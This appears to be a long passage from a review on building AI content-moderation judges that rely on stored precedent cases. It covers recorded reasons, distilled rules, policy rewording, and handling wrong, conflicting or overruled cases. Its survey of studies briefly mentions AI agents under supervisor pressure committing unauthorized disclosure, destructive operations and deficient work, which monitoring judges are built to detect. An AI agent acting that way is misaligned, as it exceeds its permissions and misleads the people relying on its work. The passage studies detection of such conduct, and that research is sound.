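Examples that separated the features helped, but the model still followed the wrong feature on almost a third of the test items when the standard feature was the intended one. The replacements were ordinary texts rather than edited copies of one another, so closely matched pairs could help more or less than these did. Yao and colleagues don't settle this either, because they never showed a judge near-copies with opposite outcomes together.

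There is good evidence that balancing the outcomes of the examples guards against an unwanted change of operating point, but Ahmad and colleagues' error counts give no reason to expect better discrimination. Balance also doesn't remove recency bias. Zhao and colleagues' model favored "negative" when two positive examples came first and two negative ones last. Rotating the order and combining the verdicts would address this, but would require several calls per target. Forcing a balance among retrieved cases can also cause over-flagging, as *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* showed.

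Naming the deciding feature has the strongest support of the three for models tuned to follow instructions. An instruction raised accuracy on the standard feature by 12.2 points, more than the separating examples did, and it can be a single sentence, such as "what matters is who owns the property, not whether the reply mentions a lock". The original GPT-3 model gained only 1.6 points from instructions.

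Instructions and explanations work less well when the intended feature concerns form rather than meaning. Telling text-davinci-002 to go by whether two sentences used the same words lowered its accuracy on that feature by 3.8 points, and adding an explanation after each example raised it by only 3.1 points. Most features that decide cases under a content policy, such as ownership or purpose, concern meaning. For a clause that limits the length of quotations from a book, a program that counts the words would be safer than another example.

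## Recorded reasons and rules drawn from cases

A stored case marked "compliant" doesn't show which of its facts decided it. If a moderator clears the hobbyist's padlock reply, a later judge could attribute the decision to the user's ownership, the hobby, or the low value of what a practice padlock protects. Some recent AI judges address this in two ways. They store the moderator's reason with the case, which the reason model of precedent requires anyway, and they turn the case into a general rule that is added to the policy text.

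### Adding a reason to each case

*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test of whether recorded reasons help. Its judge reads a log of an AI agent's actions and decides whether the agent behaved safely. A program builds a store of example cases by grouping similar logs and picking the most typical one from each group. A language model then receives each chosen log with its correct label and writes an explanation that leads to that label. For each new log, the system finds the eight stored cases with the most similar content and keeps the three that best match the new log's scenario, type of risk and agent behavior.

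These are the accuracy figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on R-Judge, a public collection of agent logs:

| What the judge gets besides the log | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| A request to reason step by step | 77.8% |
| Three similar cases, outcomes only | 83.3% |
| Three random cases with reasons | 82.8% |
| Every stored case with reasons | 72.0% |
| Three similar cases with reasons | 96.1% |

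The published rates are consistent with a test of 564 logs. If so, showing the judge similar cases without reasons corrected a net 12 verdicts, and adding the reasons corrected another 72. Reasons from unrelated cases hardly helped, and showing every stored case at once made the judge perform worse than it did with no cases.

The reasons came from a model that had been given the right answer, so the result may not carry over to reasons that moderators write. Cases with reasons may also lead the judge to reason in the same style. That can't fully explain the result, because asking the judge to reason step by step lowered its accuracy when it had no cases.

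Stored cases with reasons can also convey how strict the policy's authors are. A larger test had two versions, one with the ambiguous logs labeled strictly and the other with them labeled leniently. On its own, Gemini was right on 68.0% of the strict version and 82.6% of the lenient one. With cases drawn from the matching version, it reached 91.3% and 91.4%.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) use the same design in *Workerville*, but with reasons written by people. They study how pressure from supervisors and peers affects AI agents, and use three judges to detect unauthorized disclosure, destructive operations and deficient work. Three experts reviewed each of the 956 stored cases, settled their disagreements, and recorded a label, the evidence for it and a reason. Each judge receives a written criterion and the three most similar cases.

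The Workerville judges matched human verdicts on 98.0%, 97.5% and 95.0% of their test records. Each test had 200 records, half of them unsafe. But Luo and colleagues only compared language models that used the same store. They never removed the cases or the reasons, so the high accuracy doesn't show that either helped. The test records also came from the same 210 tasks as the stored cases. The researchers kept the test runs out of the store, but it may still have held near-copies from other runs of the same tasks.

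### Keeping rules and cases in two stores

A reason attached to a case reaches the judge only when the search retrieves that case. Some systems therefore also extract a general rule from the reason and show it for every target. Databricks' *MemAlign* is one example, and the description and results below are the company's own account. The system works in five steps:

1. An expert reviews a verdict and explains in ordinary language what is wrong with it.
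2. A language model extracts a guideline from the explanation and adds it to a store of rules, called semantic memory.
3. The system saves notable examples, especially ones the judge got wrong, in a store of cases, called episodic memory.
4. For each new target, the prompt includes every rule and the five most similar cases.
5. The judge reads both and gives its verdict.

In one of the company's examples, a judge approves a database query because it runs correctly, but an expert rejects it because it reads raw tables instead of the company's certified versions. The resulting rule, "Always prefer certified views over raw tables", can affect a later query that looks nothing like the first.

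Databricks reports that updating the judge with up to 50 examples costs about $0.03 and takes 40 seconds, compared with $1 to $5 and 9 to 85 minutes for programs that search for a better prompt. The judge was often more than 90% accurate on examples the experts had already commented on, but in those cases it may simply retrieve the example it is judging. On new examples, MemAlign was better than the other programs at judging whether answers were correct and about as good on the other criteria.

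The company also removed each store in turn on one dataset, which tested whether a model interpreted technical terms correctly, and performance fell both times. With five or fewer examples, experts' explanations helped slightly more than labels alone, but the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew. A team with many decided cases may therefore gain less from writing reasons than a team with only a few.

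### What each store contributes

Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the two stores more fully in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, though not on policy judgments. Three of their seven tasks had factual answers, such as whether a medical statement is true. The other four were about whether a particular person had chosen a game, book, anime series or film.

A critic model saw the first model's answer and the correct one, then wrote a critique with three parts: the correct answer, an explanation for that question, and a broader lesson. The critic had to restate the correct answer first because it otherwise sometimes defended its own mistake. To make the rules, the researchers had a model summarize all the critiques. These are average accuracies over the seven tasks, calculated from the published scores:

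| Input | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| Five similar cases, outcomes only | 61.4% | 68.8% |
| Five similar cases with critiques | 62.8% | 67.8% |
| Rules only | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| Rules and cases with critiques | 63.0% | 68.9% |

Cases with critiques performed better than rules in 12 of 14 comparisons. Using both together was better than using either alone in 8 of the 14, but the average gain over cases with critiques was only 0.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.1 for o4-mini. For o4-mini, the complete system was barely better than cases that recorded only outcomes.

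Compared with bare outcomes, the critiques improved results on the personal choices by 2.9 and 1.8 points and worsened them on the factual tasks by 0.7 and 4.5 points. A vague clause is like the personal choices in one way, because a judge can't know in advance how its authors want it read. But a moderator can record the actual reason for a ruling, whereas the critic could only guess why someone had picked a film.

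Poor rules can greatly reduce a judge's accuracy when they are given without cases. On a ranking task with four possible answers, the open-weight model Mixtral 8x22B scored 60.4% without help and 27.6% with only the rules that o4-mini had distilled. With similar cases and critiques it scored 81.6%, and adding the rules raised this to 85.6%. Mixtral is old, and stronger judges may be better at ignoring poor rules.

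Hassell and colleagues also measured how easily a critique sways a model, which they call suggestibility:

S = (accuracy with a critique for the right answer) − (accuracy with a critique for the wrong answer).

The critique in this test was about the same question the model had to answer. On a task that involved identifying which paper an article cites, GPT-4o-mini had a suggestibility of 6.4 points when it saw only a right or wrong answer, and 40.0 when it also saw a critique supporting that answer. It was right 85.6% of the time without help, so correct critiques could account for at most 14.4 of those 40 points, and misleading ones must have lowered its accuracy by at least 25.6. A recorded reason can make both sound and mistaken rulings more persuasive.

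*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to legal compliance. Its judges have a third store, for conflicts and close calls. When an expert commented "hard to say" on one verdict, the system filed the case there and drew no general rule from it.

Three legal experts labeled 249 answers, and their majority verdicts served as the reference. The published rates imply these counts:

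| Set-up | Violations caught, out of 22 | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no stored feedback | 13 | 5 | 94.4% |
| One judge with feedback on 50 cases | 18 | 7 | 95.6% |
| Three judges with feedback, majority vote | 21 | 2 | 98.8% |

With feedback, the single judge caught five more violations but raised two more false alarms. This barely changes accuracy, because violations are so rare that a judge that found every answer compliant would score 91.2%. Cui and colleagues did not test the rule and case stores separately, so the gain could come from either or both. They also did not test three judges without feedback.

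Their system derives a rule from a single corrected case. In one case, a user asked how to trace people who had misused their portrait, and the answer mentioned databases of leaked personal information. The resulting rule covers "any methods" that may involve obtaining other people's personal information, and requires a statement that generally only law enforcement or lawyers may use them. Read literally, it would also apply to advice on using a public land register to find out who owns a plot of land. The system checks each new rule for conflicts with existing rules, but an overly broad rule may not conflict with any of them.

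### Rewriting a rule or prescribing how to read it

A policy team can also supply the missing information without cases. He et al., whose five judges often disagreed about the rules in Anthropic's constitution, tried two ways of doing so.

The first leaves the rule unchanged and tells every judge how to read it. The researchers wrote 12 instructions based on principles that courts use to interpret statutes. Two call for the narrow and broad readings, and the other ten are more specific, such as a principle against adding anything the text omits. The researchers tested the instructions on the five most divisive rules with 5,000 conversations.

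Disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges received no instruction, but the best instruction varied by rule. Many instructions helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, while only a few helped with the rule on acting solely for humanity's benefit. A team would have to choose an instruction for each rule.

In the second method, He and colleagues rewrote the rule. They used one judge, Qwen2.5, and treated its verdicts under the 12 instructions as those of 12 readers. They gave a smaller model the rule and three conversations on which these readers disagreed, and it proposed ten new wordings. The program kept the wording with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the improvement fell below 0.01.

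In another version, they trained the rewriting model with the reward

r = (1 − β)(1 − D) + β(1 − e),

where D is the average entropy, e measures how much the wording changed, and β sets the balance between them. The first part rewards agreement, and the second discourages unnecessary edits.

The best revisions lowered disagreement sharply on 5,000 new conversations:

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
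|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture and similar treatment | "not promote or condone" it | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" privacy, property and related rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought and expression | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
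| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

For each of these revisions, most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. An answer that describes the history of torture without condemning it arguably breaks the original rule but complies with the new one. The new rule also makes clear that a reply about a spreadsheet formula complies, since it neither opposes nor promotes torture.

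Anthropic may have meant this, but we can't tell that from agreement among readers. The low entropy also comes from one model reading each rule in 12 ways, so five different models could still disagree about the new wording.

### Similar passages or a structured test

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (*Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, 2026) compare a written method of analysis with retrieved legal material. They gave seven language models the facts of 13 European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of assembly and asked whether the state had violated that right. The Court's decisions were the reference answers.

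Under the established doctrine for this right, the judge asks whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was justified and what follows. One set-up added only an outline of these steps. Another retrieved similar passages from the Court's own guide to its case law. A third used a graph that links each step to its legal questions and relevant precedents. The last two combined the passages with the graph, one by placing them side by side and the other by merging them into an outline for the particular case.

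| Added to the facts | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5, high reasoning | Average of all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.9% | 64.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% |
| Outline of the doctrine | 76.9% | 77.0% | 92.4% | 74.9% |
| Similar passages | 100% | 100% | 53.9% | 80.2% |
| Structured graph | 92.3% | 87.2% | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| Passages and graph, side by side | 100% | 100% | 76.9% | 90.1% |
| Passages and graph, merged | 100% | 84.7% | 100% | 95.6% |

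On average, the outline alone added two points, which could be due to chance, while the merged version added almost 23. Engel and colleagues conclude that the more fully a prompt represents doctrine, the more strongly the doctrine guides the model.

The results for individual models are less consistent. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 finished training before the Court decided the 13 cases, so they could not have memorized the outcomes. Both did better with similar passages than with the graph. GPT-5 did much worse with the passages than without them. With only 13 cases, each case is worth 7.7 points, so the ranking of the set-ups could easily change in a larger test.

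The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of precedents from the effect of structure, because the graph contains precedents too. GPT-5 wrote the merged outlines for every model. It was told not to assess the case, but it still chose which questions were decisive and which precedents applied, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5's work. The guide dates from 2025 and could mention some of the test cases.

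Engel and colleagues used language models from the set being tested to score the quality of the legal reasoning. They combined these scores with automatic measures, and the total predicted a correct outcome with an area under the ROC curve of 0.604, where 0.5 is chance. A well-argued reason is therefore weak evidence that the ruling is right, and a person should check the outcome before the case enters a store of reasons written by AI judges.

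### Three ways to record one ruling

If the policy team rules that the hobbyist's padlock reply complies with the clause on breaking into property, the quickest way to record the ruling is to store the exchange with the label "compliant". The clause doesn't change, and the ruling takes effect as soon as the search can find it. But a judge may conclude that hobbies are exempt and approve a reply about a colleague's locker. The search may also miss the case when a user asks about their own patio door.

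The team could add a reason: "Compliant because the user says the padlock is theirs, and nothing in the conversation suggests otherwise." A judge that follows it can tell the locker case apart from this one and can apply the ruling to a cyclist who has lost a key. The reason takes a minute to write, but it has to be the one that decided the case. If a moderator wrote "hobbyists may learn about locks" instead, the ruling would extend to the locker. The first reason doesn't settle what to do when there are grounds to doubt the user.

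Rewriting the clause reaches every target. It might read "no practical help with getting into property unless the user credibly claims a right to enter it". The judge could then clear the reply about the user's own patio door without a precedent, and users could read the rule that applies to them. But the new wording may also change verdicts nobody meant to change. For example, the judge might reject a reply that tells a locksmithing student how pin tumbler locks open, because the student has no particular property in mind and claims no right to enter any. Before adopting the clause, the team should judge its stored cases under both wordings and review every verdict that changes.

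Automatically deriving a rule from a case carries the same risk, often without that review. Suppose a hiker caught in a blizzard asks a chatbot how to force the door of a locked mountain hut, and a moderator approves the chatbot's instructions because the hiker's life is in danger. A model asked to draw a general rule from this case might write "help with entry is allowed when the user has an urgent need". A burglar could then get help by claiming to have left medicine in someone else's flat.

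The damage depends on how often the judge sees the ruling. If the search retrieves five cases from a store of 500, the average case appears in 1% of prompts, and a case about a blizzard would probably appear less often. The distilled rule would appear in every prompt. The team would do better to keep the ruling as a case, with the danger to life as its reason, until several other rulings have the same reason. It could then draft a narrow rule and test it on requests such as the burglar's before showing it to the judge.

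## Wrong, conflicting and outdated cases

A wrong ruling in a case store can affect the verdict in every later case where the search retrieves it. Suppose a moderator mistakenly clears the reply about the neighbor's padlocked shed. A judge that sees this case may then clear a reply about a colleague's locker. If the system stores that verdict too, the next judge finds two precedents for clearing replies that help people open someone else's lock.

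### Deciding the stored cases again

Yao and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a checker, a separate model call, re-decides each retrieved case from its facts and the policy. The judge then receives the checker's decision instead of the recorded one. The store held 468 cases under the fictional policies, and a keyword search retrieved three for each of 34 borderline requests. Almost all the retrieved cases were near-copies of the request. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the judge, and the checker was either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5. One version of each checker decided every case in a separate call. The other screened all three cases together and made separate calls only for uncertain cases and the closest matches.

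The researchers reversed a quarter of the recorded outcomes, either at random or in the cases that ranked highest in the searches. The table shows how far, in percentage points, decisions moved toward the reversed outcomes, compared with decisions based on an error-free store.

| What the judge sees | Random errors | Errors in top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | +18.3 | +40.2 |
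| Recorded outcomes, with an instruction to re-derive each one | +10.8 | +39.2 |
| Recorded outcomes, most common verdict of four runs | +17.6 | +43.1 |
| The checker's outcomes (four versions) | −2.0 to +5.9 | +4.9 to +9.8 |
| Facts without outcomes | +2.9 | +16.7 |
| No past cases | +7.8 | +18.6 |

Errors in top-ranked cases do more harm because the judge sees only three cases per request. Telling the judge to work out each past decision for itself hardly helped. Taking the most common of four verdicts didn't help either, since all four were based on the same wrong outcomes.

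By this measure, re-deciding removed most of the damage. It did worse by the measure that Yao and colleagues had planned, which sets the direction of an error differently. Suppose the search finds two cases that deserve denial and one that deserves approval, and the store wrongly records one of the denials as an approval. The measure in the table bases the direction on the store's error, so a change toward approval counts as +1 and a change toward denial as −1. The planned measure uses the outcomes the judge sees instead. If the checker decides all three cases correctly, the request scores zero. If it wrongly denies only the approvable case, the judge sees three denials, and a change toward denial counts as +1.

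The planned measure therefore also counts the checker's own mistakes. With random errors, unchecked use scored 15.7 points and the four versions of the check scored 7.8 to 10.8, a cut of 31% to 50%. All four fell short of the 70% target, and the interval for each cut includes zero. The checker never reads the recorded outcomes, so it makes mistakes even when the store has none. With an error-free store, decisions based on the checker's outcomes differed from unchecked decisions 21.6% to 30.4% of the time, while repeating the unchecked decision changed it 14.7% of the time.

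So replacing every recorded outcome could do more harm than good in a store with few errors. An operator could instead send a case to a person when the checker disagrees with the record. The check may also work less well elsewhere, because DeepSeek had already confirmed most of the stored outcomes, which makes it look better as a checker.

A checker can also share the blind spots of the model that made the original decision. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. With n judges and an average correlation ρ, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

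n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

Hiding the outcomes of past cases takes less work than re-deciding the cases. It did about as well as the checkers when errors were random, but when the errors were in top-ranked cases, it left a shift of 16.7 points. The judge never saw the wrong outcomes, so they can't have caused this shift. The shift is measured against decisions based on correct outcomes, and hiding the outcomes removes the correct ones too. The shift was even larger when the judge saw no past cases at all.

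On 44 clearer requests that the rules settle, the facts of past cases helped even without the outcomes. DeepSeek was right on 96.2% of these requests when it saw only the facts, and on 89.4% when it saw no past cases. But on borderline requests, a judge that can't see outcomes can't learn how strict the reviewers have been, and the facts of approvable cases can push it toward denial.

### Ranking conflicting precedents

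Two retrieved cases can point in opposite directions even if neither moderator made an obvious mistake. *When Precedents Clash* by Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) formalizes how common-law courts choose between conflicting precedents:

1. Set aside any precedent that a court with the power to do so has overruled.
2. Set aside any earlier decision of the same court that ignored a binding precedent. Lawyers call such a decision per incuriam. A lower court can't disregard a higher court's decision on this ground.
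3. Keep only the precedents from the highest remaining court.
4. Follow the most recent of these.

The procedure always gives a single answer if the decisions have a strict order in time. Di Florio and colleagues allow for ties in that order, because a court can't take account of a ruling that another court issued the same day or week.

A policy team could rank its decision-makers in the same way. Suppose an appeals panel rules in March that the reply about the neighbor's shed is a violation, and in June a moderator clears an almost identical reply. A judge in July should follow the panel, even though its ruling is older. If the panel had deliberately reversed itself in May, the May ruling would apply. If two moderators of equal rank disagree on the same day, a person has to settle the conflict.

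The team should keep overruled cases in the store, hidden from the judge and linked to the rulings that displaced them, because an overruled precedent can regain its force. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes how this can happen if the overruling decision had itself ignored a binding authority.

### Weighing precedents by their track record

Ranking by authority doesn't help if all the precedents come from moderators of equal rank. *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, 2025) proposes a Log-Odds Precedent Aggregator, which instead weighs each precedent by how well it has predicted other decisions. The aggregator finds the precedents that apply to a new case under the result model. Each has a reliability θ, the share of other cases it applied to that had the same outcome.

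In terms of the lock-picking clause, the method adds up

V = (1 − K) log(b / (1 − b)) + Σᵢ log(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) − Σⱼ log(θⱼ / (1 − θⱼ)),

where K is the number of applicable precedents, b is the share of violations among all stored cases, i runs over the precedents for a violation and j over those for compliance. The probability of a violation is 1/(1 + e⁻ⱽ). The first term is a correction. Each reliability already reflects how common the outcomes are, so without it the sum would count that base rate K times instead of once.

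Suppose 60% of stored cases are violations. One applicable precedent favors a violation and has a reliability of 80%, and an opposing one has a reliability of 90%. Then

V = −log(0.6/0.4) + log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.9/0.1) = −0.41 + 1.39 − 2.20 = −1.22,

which gives a 23% probability of a violation, so the system clears the reply.

Now suppose two more precedents favor a violation, each with a reliability of 60%. V stays at −1.22, because a precedent that is right no more often than the base rate adds no information, whereas a simple vote would flag the reply three to one. The full method also drops redundant precedents and averages over many plausible values of each reliability to allow for uncertainty.

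Morello and colleagues tested the method on 201 US court opinions about whether police had grounds to hold a driver longer on suspicion of drug offenses. The F1 scores are averages over the two outcomes. In the last column, undecided cases count as wins for the prosecution, the more common result.

| Method | Cases decided | F1, decided cases | F1, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide only if all applicable precedents agree | 68.7% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
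| Majority vote | 82.9% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Log-Odds Precedent Aggregator | 85.9% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest, a standard machine-learning method | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

The aggregator's lead over a majority vote is negligible. Its practical advantage is that it uses fewer precedents, averaging 2.5 per decision compared with 6.1 for an earlier probabilistic voting method. A platform with people available for hard cases might prefer to decide only when all the precedents agree. That rule scored highest on the cases it decided, although those cases were probably easier.

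The data had no dates, so the test doesn't show what happens when a once-reliable precedent goes out of date. The reliability score measures agreement with other decisions, which may be wrong. If later judges copied a mistaken precedent, their verdicts would raise its score.

### Relabeling cases after a policy change

CaseLaw, the voting system at Xiaohongshu, adapts to a new policy by changing the labels of stored cases. Lu and colleagues tested this with four new exemptions to the policy on hostility between men and women. One covers sad but not hostile posts, such as those about missing a former partner, and another covers factual posts about a single person that don't generalize to a whole gender. The exemptions changed the correct labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in the collection. These are the average scores over the four risk levels:

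| System | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.8% | 45.9% | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Few-shot | 64.9% | 54.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while Class-RAG lost more than 12. A rough calculation suggests that Class-RAG hardly adapted. A judge that had been right on 79% of posts and ignored the new exemptions would still be right on 79% of the posts whose labels stayed the same, or 63% of all posts. It would also now be right on the few changed posts that it had previously got wrong.

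The test is good evidence that relabeling works, but weak evidence that it works better than rewriting the policy. Lu and colleagues deliberately left the few-shot system's examples unchanged. The zero-shot judge, which relied on policy text alone, performed poorly even under the old policy, and a stronger judge might apply the four exemptions correctly from the text.

Relabeling also takes more work on a live platform than in the experiment, where annotators had already supplied the new labels. If the changes were evenly spread, about 8,000 of the 40,000 stored cases needed a new label. Lu and colleagues suggest using keywords and sample posts to find affected cases, then having moderators review the results. Any case the search misses still counts toward the old outcome.

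Rewriting the policy is faster and reaches every target, but it leaves the old cases in the store, so a judge that reads both needs both updated at the same time. Some old cases can't be relabeled because they lack a fact that has only now become relevant. For example, if the lock-picking policy gains an exemption for locksmiths with a verified license, a moderator can't relabel an old reply to a self-described locksmith unless someone recorded whether the license was real. Without that record, the team should retire the case.

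### When an old case contradicts the new text

When an older case conflicts with the current policy text, the judge should follow the text, just as a court follows a new statute over older conflicting rulings. Telling the judge to do so may not be enough. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites a finding by Camassa and Shiller that repeated contradictory examples can lead models to follow the examples instead of the instruction. General capability tests did not predict well which models would do this. Leaving superseded cases out of the prompt is therefore safer than relying on an instruction, but it requires storing the policy version with each case.

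The old text may still apply to events before the change. If a store shortens its refund period in June, a customer who bought a game in May may be entitled to the old terms. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem with Chinese court judgments from the years after a new Civil Code replaced several older laws in 2021. Nine models scored above 70% at picking the right provisions when the new code applied, but below 25% when an older law did.

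The models did well on separate questions about which provisions were old and when each law applies, so ignorance of the law probably wasn't the main cause of their errors. A hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 16%. An AI judge would be safer if a program compared the dates and supplied only the policy version that applies.

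### Whether models notice that a precedent has been overruled

The most direct test is *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* by Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025). It uses 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. Five models received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and had to name every case it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 73.3% of pairs and GPT-5 in 71.2%. When the question named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 was right 75.4% of the time. Gemini was right only 42.4% of the time, mostly because it answered "unknown".

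Both models always rejected the impossible claim that the earlier case had overruled the later one, but they could do that just by comparing dates. Current models are much stronger and moderation rulings are far shorter, but the test always supplied the overruling decision. If a search retrieves only the old case, the judge can't tell that it has been overruled unless the store records that.

An incomplete record can be worse than none for the cases it misses. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked AI judges to check answers that cited internet technical standards. Some answers cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, and sometimes also a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, they caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then removed half of the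 replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force:

| Judge | Caught without the record | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not solve the problem. A warning that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about older standards that were still valid. An operator who marks some cases as overruled should therefore not mark all the others as current unless someone has checked them.

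*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that language models relied too heavily on legal sources that look authoritative but contain false information. Larger models were more susceptible, so a more capable judge won't necessarily rely less on a bad record.

### When a judge's verdicts become its own precedents

An easy way to build a case store is to save the judge's own verdicts. This makes later verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a judge without precedents is right 60% of the time on a borderline request that keeps recurring. Two of its verdicts then match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If the system stores the first verdict and the judge always follows it, all the verdicts match. But there is a 40% chance that they are all wrong, so the expected accuracy is still 60%.

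If each verdict has a 60% chance of being correct, storing the majority of three independent verdicts as the precedent would raise that chance only to 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 65%. Having someone with authority over the policy decide the first case of each recurring kind would be better.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this kind of loop with AI agents that retrieve records of their own past work. The agents, which mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini, began with a small store of examples and then followed one of four rules about what to add:

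| What the agent adds | Health-record questions | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All its outputs | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that match the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything made the health-records and driving agents perform worse than storing nothing. Screening by a language model helped the health-records agent a great deal, but the driving agent still did worse than with its original examples. The network task is closest to an AI judge's work because the agent labels each item. In that task, storing everything and storing nothing differed by only three of 1,200 cases, so the harm to an AI judge may be smaller than the other two tasks suggest.

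CaseLaw keeps new verdicts in a separate log until moderators have checked a sample. A batch enters the library if the moderators agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. This filter is useful, but some bad batches will pass. If 8% of a batch's labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 has an 18% chance of containing five or fewer errors.

Deleting a bad precedent doesn't undo its influence on verdicts already stored. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call the underlying process "error reproduction". An agent acts on a faulty rule, the system stores a record of what it did, and a model later derives the same faulty rule from that record. Their alternative keeps the records, writes new guidance for each task when needed, and then discards that guidance. Averaged over three sets of tasks and three models, agents succeeded on 59.9% of tasks with this method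 and 49.0% with stored rules. Not all of the gain comes from discarding guidance, because the method also learns when to write it.

The same thing could happen with the rule "hobbyists may learn about locks". If the policy team deletes it after a month, the store still contains every reply that the judge cleared because of it, and a model that summarizes those cases could write the rule again. The system should record which rules and precedents the judge saw for each stored verdict. When the team withdraws a rule or precedent, it can find the verdicts that may have depended on it and have a person decide those cases again.
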